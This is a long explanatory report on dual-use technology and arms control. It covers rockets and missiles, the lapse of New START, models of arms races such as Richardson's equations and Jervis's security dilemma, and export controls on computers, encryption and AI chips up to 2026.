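The export rules also affected Indian technology with little military value. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on the Indian space agency and a Russian supplier over a contract for engines that burn liquid hydrogen. Such engines are poorly suited to missiles because the fuel must be kept at about minus 253 degrees Celsius. Russia then agreed to sell finished engines but not the know-how, and India did not fly its own version successfully until 2014. By then Agni missiles had been in service for years. India joined the MTCR in 2016.

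North Korea put satellites into orbit in 2012 and 2016 on a large liquid-fuelled rocket called the Unha. Many other governments regarded the programme as cover for developing an intercontinental missile, and the UN Security Council had already forbidden North Korea any launch that used ballistic missile technology. The Unha took days to set up at a well-known site, whereas the intercontinental missiles North Korea tested in 2017 had different engines and travelled on large trucks. The space launches probably taught North Korea's engineers about staging and guidance, but outsiders who watched only the Unha would have missed the development of these missiles.

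Iran built its first satellite launcher, which reached orbit in 2009, largely from its Shahab-3 medium-range missile. Vaynman and Volpe report that specialists consider Iran's main launchers badly suited to carrying weapons. The specialists were more concerned when Iran's Revolutionary Guards launched a satellite from a mobile launcher in 2020, and when Iran tested a solid-fuelled satellite rocket in 2022. A mobile, solid-fuelled launcher lacks the features that distinguished American and Soviet space rockets from missiles after 1970. To serve as a long-range missile, it would still need a re-entry vehicle that worked over long distances, which Iran could not easily test without other countries noticing.

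Export controls delayed some of these programmes and made them more expensive, but all three countries still built long-range missiles. North Korea and Iran also traded missile technology with each other outside the regime.

### Looser export rules and commercial launchers

All the MTCR's members, including Russia, must agree to change its rules, so the United States has reinterpreted them on its own. In 2020 it relaxed its policy on drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour. In January 2025 the Biden administration allowed officials to consider, case by case, exporting large rockets, including space launchers, to trusted partners. In September 2025 the Trump administration said it would treat large drones more like fighter aircraft than like missiles. These changes help allies and American manufacturers, but they make it harder for the United States to ask other exporters to show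 restraint.

Commercial launch companies have meanwhile changed the typical space rocket, and reuse has made the largest launchers look even less like weapons. SpaceX first landed an orbital rocket's booster in 2015, and in 2024 it launched its Falcon rockets more than 130 times. Its boosters have landing legs and steering fins, which a missile would not need, and the company loads very cold liquid oxygen shortly before lift-off.

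In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe thought reusable boosters saved little money and still classed long-range rockets as a niche technology. SpaceX's launch rate suggests they underestimated the savings. Their classification holds up better, because rockets still do little except carry payloads, although governments, armies and businesses now depend much more on those payloads.

Smaller launchers have become more like missiles. China and Iran have launched satellites from road vehicles. In 2023 the American company Firefly launched a satellite for the US Space Force 27 hours after receiving the order, though such launches normally take weeks or months to prepare. Armed forces want this speed so that they can replace satellites lost in a war. If many countries acquire such launchers, a rocket's readiness will be weaker evidence of its purpose than it was in the 1970s.

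### The expiry of New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces ended on 5 February 2026. New START, signed in 2010, had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 on-site inspections a year. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) notes that no successor was in sight and that the two largest nuclear arsenals had no formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades. But inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

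Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements and found that governments concluded 17 with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. They attribute successful verification to a period when rivals were highly vulnerable to each other but had some mutual trust. The lapse of New START fits that explanation better than one based on technology, because Russian and American missiles had not become harder to tell from space launchers.

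Outsiders can still find new silos, even where no treaty has ever applied. In 2021 researchers in California used commercial satellite photographs to find about 120 under construction in the desert near Yumen, in north-western China. The photographs could not show how many of the silos would hold missiles, or how many warheads each missile would carry.

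## How arms races are modelled when rivals cannot tell civilian from military work

A government that finds a rival's new missile silos has to decide how many missiles to build. The decision is harder when it finds a reactor or an aircraft factory, which may have no military purpose. Since the First World War, researchers have modelled how rivals react to each other's arms. Much later, they began to study what happens when one side mistakes the other's civilian work for arms.

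### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He published his first equations about the causes of war in 1919 and developed them in the 1930s, but most scholars learned of them only from a book that appeared in 1960, after his death. His model describes two countries with arms levels x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

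dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is how fast the first country's arms are growing. The term ky is that country's reaction to its rival's arms, so a more fearful country has a larger k. Richardson called the term −ax fatigue. The more arms a country already has, the more the expense discourages it from adding to them. The constant g stands for grievances, which are any hostility that does not depend on what the rival has built. The second equation describes the other country in the same way.

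Some governments have openly followed a rule like this. Before 1914, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined (Ron Smith, 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*).

The two countries settle at a stable level of arms if ab > kl. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) interpret this to mean that economic self-restraint (ab) must outweigh mutual fear (kl).

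In an invented example, a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 10, with time in years and arms in arbitrary units. The race is stable because ab, at 1, is greater than kl, at 0.25. When each side has 10 units, each adds 5 − 10 + 10 = 5 units a year. At 30 units each, the sum is 15 − 30 + 10 = −5, so both cut back. At 20 units each, the terms sum to zero, so both sides stay there.

If k and l rise to 1.5, kl becomes 2.25. When both sides have 20 units, each adds 20 a year. When both have 40, each adds 30, and the equations set no limit on this growth. Richardson thought such growth could lead to war, though it might equally lead to bankruptcy.

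An unstable arms race can also lead to disarmament. If the two countries in the last example felt goodwill instead of grievance, so that g = h = −10, then 20 units each would be a tipping point. Both would arm without limit if they started slightly above it, and disarm if they started slightly below. Richardson believed that the European powers had been close to such a balance in 1907 and 1908, and that slightly less arming then might have prevented the First World War, though few historians would explain it so simply.

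Adding countries makes stability harder to achieve. If a is 1 and k is 0.6, two countries would reach stable levels of arms, but three that each reacted to both of the others would not.

Delay can have the same effect. Faria and Martynyuk assume that governments respond late, because intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory building all take time. Beyond a certain delay, two countries that meet the condition ab > kl correct their arms levels too late, and those levels swing ever more widely. For the stable example above, the limit by their formula is π/3, or just over one year, a third of what an earlier analysis had suggested. The result depends on each country responding late to the burden of its own arms as well as to its rival's arms. If only the response to the rival were late, arms levels in the example would settle however long the delay.

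### Counting a rival's factories as arms

Richardson's countries know exactly what their rivals have. Suppose instead that each country in the stable example also has 40 units of civilian investment, in aircraft factories perhaps, and that its rival cannot tell what they are for and counts half of them as arms. Each side now reacts to 20 units that do not exist as weapons. Since the two are identical, both settle where

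0 = 0.5 × (x + 20) − x + 10

which gives x = 40. This is again only an illustration, but in it each side's arms have doubled although neither has become more hostile or converted a single factory. Half of the increase is a direct response to the imaginary weapons. The other half is a response to the real weapons that the rival built for the same reason.

The closer the countries are to instability, the more a mistake of this size matters. With k and l at 0.9, they would settle at 100 units of arms each if they judged each other correctly and at 280 if they made this mistake. Economic growth increases the effect. In the original example, if civilian investment on each side grew by 10 units a year, arms on each side would eventually grow by 5 units a year for as long as that growth continued.

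Ignoring a rival's civilian capacity would also be a mistake if the rival meant to convert it to military use, as French delegates at the League of Nations feared Germany would.

### Jervis's four cases

Richardson took the strength of each side's reaction as given. The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, tried to explain why it varies. He argued that the security dilemma depends mainly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether a state's defensive forces look different from the forces it would need for an attack.

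If defenders have the advantage, an extra regiment protects its owner more than it threatens the neighbours, so both sides can feel fairly safe. If defensive forces also look different from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone. Forts with fixed guns, for example, cannot be used to invade. An aggressor would have to acquire something else, such as heavy mobile artillery, and its neighbours would usually have time to respond.

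| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | There is a security dilemma, but states can often find levels of arms that leave both reasonably safe. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | There is no security dilemma, but aggression may succeed. Peaceful states can show what they are, and others get some warning of an attack. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no need for offensive forces, and aggressors give themselves away. |

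Jervis thought that in most periods of history defence had the advantage but offensive and defensive forces were hard to tell apart (top right). Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, because its leaders believed that attackers had a large advantage and saw little difference between the two kinds of forces. He wrote that if those leaders had understood their weapons, Europe would have been in the bottom right, where defence has the advantage and the two kinds can be told apart. The claim about defence is plausible, since the trenches soon demonstrated its advantage. The claim about telling forces apart is hard to reconcile with his remark a few pages earlier that nobody could have separated offensive from defensive weapons in Europe during most of the decades before the war.

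Critics had long doubted that anyone could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the disarmament talks between the wars, said that how a weapon was classed depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis still thought the clear cases mattered, but he agreed that many others were unclear. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive.

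His best example is the missile submarine. Land-based missiles can destroy other land-based missiles before launch, so each side worries when the other builds more. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate for many military targets, and they could not find enemy submarines. Either country could therefore build more of them without forcing the other to respond, which in Richardson's terms brings k close to zero. But this worked only if each government ignored the size of the other's arsenal, and some American strategists thought that falling behind in numbers would look like weakness.

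The later paper *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) questions whether a greater advantage for attackers always leaves states worse off. In its model, states do best when defence is much easier than attack. They do worst when attackers have a middling advantage, because states then need many arms to deter each other. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive.

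It can also be hard to tell whether a new technology favours attackers or defenders. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that in Ukraine cheap drones and constant surveillance have made massed armoured attacks result in ruinous losses, which would help defenders, but it treats the wider question as unsettled.

### From "offensive or defensive" to "military or civilian"

Jervis mostly assumed that governments were looking at weapons. He mentioned civilian technology only in passing, mainly railways. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered building a line to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Russia alone built one, it could attack more easily. If both countries did, they would spend a lot of money and be no safer. The memorandum recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither country would build one. Jervis also observed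 that a new railway alarms neighbours more if it has no commercial value, because then it can only be for soldiers.

In 2019 the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who later wrote *Dual Use Deception* with Jane Vaynman, made the difficulty of telling civilian from military work the main question. He focused on nuclear programmes, where a neighbour's first worry is whether there is a weapons project at all. He therefore replaced the distinction between offensive and defensive with one between military and civilian, and asked whether a new technology makes it easier to produce a bomb rather than whether attack has the advantage. Rivals have reason to react only if the technology does make a bomb easier to produce, and their reaction then depends on whether it also makes peaceful and military programmes harder to tell apart.

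Volpe's example was 3D printing, which builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. By 2019 nuclear weapons laboratories in the United States and civilian nuclear companies in several countries were developing it to make parts. A printing plant can switch from one part to another without new moulds or special tools, so the Allied inspectors at Krupp would have had much less evidence to judge from if they had found a hall of printers.

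In one of Volpe's hypothetical cases, an inspector finds a file on a civilian nuclear company's computers for printing a plutonium sphere. The company says the file is for an experiment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define what counts as manufacturing a weapon, so it is unclear whether the file breaks the rules, but neighbouring governments would worry.

Volpe thought the technology could also have the opposite effect. Printers and their sensors record what they make, and suppliers could use the records to track machines, designs and materials through the supply chain. A country could then more easily prove that its programme was peaceful, while a country that wanted a bomb would have to stay outside the system and attract suspicion. A third possibility was that printing would change very little, since a simple machine shop can already make many of the parts of a basic centrifuge.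 Volpe did not test these predictions. Companies were still developing the technology, and there was no public evidence that a secret weapons programme had used it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a contest between technologies that help states hide nuclear programmes and technologies that help others find them. Allison and Herzog intend the model as a guide to thinking, not as a forecast.

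### What the absence of a warning sign proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why it is important to tell civilian and military programmes apart. In a second example, also with invented numbers, a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival's nuclear programme is for weapons. It will build its own arms if its estimate is above 10 percent. It watches for a warning sign, such as an enrichment plant that no power station needs.

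Suppose that 90 percent of weapons programmes show the sign and only 10 percent of civilian ones do. If the government sees no sign, the chance of a weapons programme is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percent, and it does not arm. Now suppose that a new technology leads most civilian programmes to build the same kind of plant, so that 80 percent of them show the sign too. The 0.9 in the formula becomes 0.2, and the result is about 11 percent. The table applies both cases to 100 programmes, of which 20 are for weapons.

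| | Sign in 10% of civilian programmes | Sign in 80% of civilian programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes that show the sign | 26 | 82 |
| Chance that one of these is for weapons | 69% | 22% |
| Programmes that do not show it | 74 | 18 |
| Chance that one of these is for weapons | 3% | 11% |

In the first case the government arms against 26 programmes, of which eight are peaceful. In the second it arms against all 100, including 80 peaceful ones, because nothing it sees can bring its estimate below 10 percent. The sign still carries some information, but not enough to change what the government does. A peaceful rival has no reason to give up a useful plant, because doing so would not reassure anyone.

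The result depends on the numbers. A government that tolerated a 15 percent risk, or one that started out less suspicious, would still be reassured by the absence of a sign. Inspectors could supply better evidence, but the access they need to catch cheating may also expose military secrets.

### How much a rival could build before anyone responded

The countries in Richardson's model never weigh evidence in this way. He said his equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that states in such models react automatically and never decide whether to build or to attack.

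In Fearon's simplest model, two equal states decide in each period whether to add one unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. Both states keep building until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. If each has n units, they are safe once

n + 1 < m × n, or n > 1 / (m − 1)

If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, two states are safe with one unit each. If the attacker needs only 1.5 to 1, they stop at three units each, and at 1.1 to 1 they stop at eleven. In this model, building up to that point prevents war, whereas Richardson feared that an arms race would end in war. But if reaching safety is too expensive, the two states may prefer to fight at the start.

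The 1 in n + 1 is the amount a state can add before its rival responds. If it could add two units, the stopping point at 1.5 to 1 would rise from three units each to five. A civilian industry that can convert quickly to weapons has much the same effect, because it lets a state add more before its rival responds. Conversion time therefore matters even when each government knows exactly what the other has today. Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in a more general version of the model, where states that are worse at monitoring a sudden build-up need more arms before they feel safe.

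### How well the models fit real arms races

Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. For simplicity, he assumed that both sides had the same coefficients and added their spending together. The equations then predict that the yearly increase in total spending will rise linearly with the total. Spending grew roughly exponentially, as the equations predict for an unstable race, and Richardson took this as support. But seven years of data give at most six yearly changes, and he chose a period he already knew had ended in war. He also noted that historians mentioned an arms race in only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

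Later tests have mostly found little support for Richardson's model. *Arms Race Modeling* statistically tests whether each side's spending depends on the other's in twelve pairs of countries or alliances that scholars commonly describe as arms races. In most of them, the two sides' spending was independent. Smith reports that most surveys of the research, including one of his own, find only limited evidence of stable equations like Richardson's. Military spending by India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 fitted an action-and-reaction pattern better than most, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. Results also change with the exchange rate used to compare two budgets, or with whether researchers count money or warheads.

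The models may fit poorly because governments often arm for domestic reasons. The German political scientist Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, thought the action-and-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and stressed the internal demands of each country's weapons policy. A powerful arms industry can make spending grow exponentially without pressure from a rival. Two countries that both fear a third can also appear to be racing each other.

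Researchers also cannot observe the coefficients directly. Richardson intended a to stand for fatigue, but Smith points out that it could equally represent bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a country moves towards the forces it wants, and the equation would look the same. Researchers have so many choices of data and method that they can keep searching until they find a version that confirms what they already believed.

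Mistaking civilian investment for military work makes this worse. In the first illustration, two countries that each counted half of the other's factories as arms settled at 40 units. Two countries that made no such mistake but had twice the grievances, with g = h = 20, would also settle at 40 units. A researcher who saw only the final arms levels could not tell the two pairs apart. Inspectors who could prove that the factories were civilian would halve the first pair's arms but would not change the second pair's.

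### When the thing being built is not a weapon

All of these models assume that rivals are building arms, and that arms cost money without earning any. Richardson's fatigue term depends on this. An engine factory can pay for itself, so a country that already has many may be more willing to build another. If x and y measured investment in engines, the fatigue coefficients a and b would be close to zero, and almost any reaction between the two countries would make kl larger than ab. The equations would predict growth without limit. That prediction might be correct, but both countries could benefit from such a race, so the growth would be a poor reason to expect a war.

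Smith reports a related objection from 1999, in which the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued that Richardson's approach stops working for military technologies with increasing returns, where each further investment yields more than the last. Such a race can settle at several levels of armament, so an arms control agreement might move both sides from a high level to a low one. The leader also tends to pull further ahead, which gives weaker opponents a reason to fight by different means, such as terrorism.

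*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* applies the objection to AI. Following Scharre, it describes AI as a diffuse general-purpose technology that nobody can count like a weapon, and says military spending on it falls far short of the growth rates that mark an arms race. On this view, the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma, and some apparent reactions to a rival may only be two armed forces modernising at the same time.

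Richardson's equations can model warships, budgets or missile accuracy, but the modeller has to choose what to measure. Current claims about an AI race between the United States and China are hard to test because different measures can support different conclusions.

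## Controls on computers, encryption and AI chips, 1949 to 2026

Governments can hardly stop all trade that might help a rival's army, so they list particular goods for export control and choose which technical properties to measure and limit. Western governments have done this since 1949, first for industrial equipment and computers, later for encryption software, and since 2022 for the chips used to train AI.

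### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris, was not founded by a treaty, and kept three lists of controlled items, one for arms, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods with military uses. Each government licensed its own exporters, but exceptions to the lists needed every member's consent, so the United States could block a French sale.

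Politics affected the controls as much as technology did. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) recounts that after China entered the Korean War, CoCom's members restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the United States wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and CoCom let exporters sell China many computers and much chip-making equipment without prior approval.

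For many items on the industrial list, officials set a technical limit that they hoped few civilian buyers would need to exceed. Ordinary milling machines move along two or three axes, while machines with more axes can shape the curved blades of a quiet submarine propeller. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold nine-axis machines to a shipyard in Leningrad by describing them to Japanese officials as simpler models. Aircraft makers also used advanced machines of this kind, so officials could use the limit only to decide which sales to examine more closely.

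CoCom dissolved in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia. It keeps one list of munitions and another of dual-use goods, but it is voluntary, has no agreed target countries, and gives no member a veto over another's sales. Changes to the lists need consensus, so Russia can block them. The United States acted alone in 2022 to keep AI chips from China, then persuaded a few allies to join.

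### Why computer limits kept going out of date

In 1996 the United States began to apply two limits to computers sold to China and certain other countries. Firms could sell civilian buyers machines of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) without a licence, but military buyers only up to 2,000. MTOPS is calculated from a computer's design.

By January 2002 the government had raised the civilian limit to 190,000. That is a 27-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every 15 months. Officials had little choice, because ordinary computers were improving almost as fast. If their speed doubles every d years, a computer with speed p reaches a fixed limit L after

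t = d × log₂(L / p)

years. With a doubling every 18 months, a desktop a tenth as fast as the limit would reach it in five years, and setting the limit twice as high would delay this by only another 18 months.

In 1999, Apple's new Power Mac G4 was fast enough to need an export licence for some countries. Apple made fun of this in an advertisement that showed tanks surrounding the computer and said the US government had classified it as a weapon.

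Buyers could also link slower machines together. In 2010 the US Air Force built a supercomputer from more than 1,700 PlayStation 3 game consoles. And if American firms refused a sale, foreign firms could often make it. Kot describes the "Run Faster" coalition, a group of American officials in the 1990s who argued that lost sales would weaken the companies the American military depended on.

The lower limit for military buyers worked only if sellers knew who their customers were. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories, without a licence. The company later pleaded guilty to breaking export law.

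### Encryption software as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and American law put encryption software on the munitions list along with tanks and missiles. By the early 1990s banks and software companies needed it too, but the State Department seldom allowed them to export strong versions for general sale.

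Export rules usually limited the length of the encryption key. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. From 1992 companies could easily get permission to export certain products with 40-bit keys, so Netscape sold a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

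Software was also much harder to stop at a border than a milling machine. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1994 the State Department let another programmer, Philip Karn, export a book of encryption code but not a floppy disk containing the same code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his own encryption program, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that computer code was speech protected by the Constitution.

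The Clinton administration first tried to keep strongly encrypted communications readable to the police. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. Civil liberties groups and most of the industry opposed the chip, and few people bought it.

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. At first this changed little. Companies could export encryption with 56-bit keys, but only if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In January 2000 the government dropped most limits on encryption for general sale. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on AI chips from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, still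 cites the 1996 order among its legal authorities.

Companies outside the United States already sold hundreds of encryption products, so the controls cost American firms business without keeping strong encryption from foreigners. Online shopping also needed strong encryption. Intelligence agencies still expected to lose access to messages they wanted to read, and no new evidence had shown that encryption was harmless. But in May 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, which made the official compromise look inadequate. Bernstein's lawsuit added pressure to relax the controls, but commercial interests probably mattered more.

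The weak keys were still a security risk in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could make many websites fall back on export-grade encryption from the 1990s. The vulnerable sites included the public website of the National Security Agency, which had fought to keep the controls.

### The chip controls of October 2022

For years the United States tried to separate civilian from military buyers in China. Kot reports that American exports to China in 2020 included about $22.6 billion of goods subject to dual-use controls, almost 98 percent of which went without a licence. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence to export advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment to make them, to any buyer in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised this rule a year later.

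Officials now measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Transfer speed mattered because companies train large models on thousands of linked chips.

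Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower links but kept almost all the computing power that matters for AI. In October 2023 officials removed the condition about links and began to count performance per square millimetre, to stop buyers from avoiding the limit by combining many small, efficient chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score of 2,368 was just below one of the new limits.

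| Nvidia chip | TPP | Speed of link to other chips | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Licence required since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Halted in April 2025, allowed again three months later |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 1,800 GB/s | Refused by default |

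In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip export licensing to most of the world. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy no advanced chips. The rule also introduced the first controls on exporting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It exempted published weights, because anyone could already download them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

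The Trump administration also loosened the controls on China. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes how the administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and let them resume three months later. In January 2026 it stopped refusing H200 exports by default. The new limits were a TPP of 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit, and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An American laboratory must test samples, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

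Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (*US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). By then China was also restricting purchases. In August it approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

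### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies could use chips without importing them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how the Singapore company Megaspeed filled data centres across South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. Quartz (2026) reports that other Chinese companies may have acquired Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 officials issued guidance stating that companies headquartered in China had needed a licence since November 2023, wherever their offices were.

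The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends the controls to rented computing power. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies. The Bureau's rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights, so at the end of 2026 the United States had no export control specifically on weights.

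Officials disagreed about the rule. In announcing the rule, the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which a former State Department official called unprecedented. Some members of Congress wanted tougher controls. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reported that the House had passed a bill on remote access and that senators were considering another to let Congress review licences for sales to China.

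Smugglers had meanwhile been evading the older controls. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a Senate hearing on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips "are being smuggled". Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. The Associated Press' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. The Justice Department was also investigating.

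### The case for controlling chips

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to build an AI model. They can copy data and algorithms almost for free, as PGP's users copied software, but advanced chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make, so officials can count them and license their sale. Research from about 2017 onwards found that language models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more computing power. Some proposals for an international treaty would also use chips to monitor large training runs.

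Lilienthal's board made a similar argument in 1946, when it hoped to control atomic weapons by controlling uranium. But uranium had few other uses, while Chinese companies can use the same chips to recommend videos, search for new medicines or plan air strikes. Kot quotes two export control specialists, Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, who say the United States treats China's ability to make advanced chips and supercomputers as a risk "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". Officials therefore don't have to work out what each buyer intends, but innocent buyers lose access too.

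The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, to limit the harm. However, a data centre could use its chips to run recommendations one month and to train a general model the next. Somebody therefore has to check what the customers are doing, which a country-wide limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

A deeper objection is that computing power is a poor measure of what makes AI dangerous. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, point out that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on small Nvidia computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train a model to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. This training also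 takes far less computing power than the rules restrict.

Gupta and Reddie also argue that the government never defined what it was trying to prevent, so it could change the limits without showing that the danger had changed. When the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited the burden on industry and harm to diplomacy, and the later debate about H200 chips was largely a negotiation over commercial interests.

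They would count an AI system as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or if it could be used that way immediately or after trivial changes. A crop-monitoring model would not qualify if it needed substantial retraining to find military targets. Regulators would test what systems can do instead of counting chips.

Their examples are convincing for specialised weapons, which the chip controls can do little to stop. They are weaker evidence about general models, which still need large numbers of chips to train and to serve many users. Inspectors also can't test a model that a Chinese company has not yet built or keeps to itself, whereas they can measure a chip before it leaves the United States.

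The controls can also look hostile. Janet Yellen, then the Treasury secretary, said in 2023 that their purpose was not to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation. One semiconductor expert told the New York Times that five years earlier such rules would have seemed like an act of war. Chinese leaders can see that the controls hold back civilian companies, and they cannot easily check an American promise that this is only a side effect. Much like Richardson's countries, China may react to a larger threat than the United States intended, for instance by investing more in its own chip industry.

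### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model rivalled leading American models in early 2025. Gupta and Reddie count R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large among strong models that Chinese companies trained on chips the rules allowed. But DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, which had nearly the full AI computing power of the chips that the 2022 rule had banned. Its success is therefore better evidence about the gap in that rule than about the stricter limits of 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and not money.

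The demand for rented and smuggled chips also suggests that Chinese companies could not get enough computing power at home. But renting and smuggling would both have weakened the controls, and nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies used in these ways. James reports that Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the domestic market by the time H200s arrived. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy local chips, but the Chinese government already wanted to stop depending on foreign ones.

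The controls probably raised costs for Chinese companies and limited how many large models they could train and run, but these companies still built strong models. The evidence does not support an estimate of the delay, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

### Why American officials see Chinese companies as military

American officials worry much less about chips in Taiwan than about the same chips in China. In an Oxford thesis, Kot uses this contrast to argue that the distinguishability of civilian and military uses depends on the country as well as the technology. A government with great influence over private companies can press them to hand over technology. Where civilian and military industry are closely integrated, the armed forces are likely to adopt civilian advances anyway. Foreign officials therefore find it hard to believe that any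 company's work in such countries is purely civilian.

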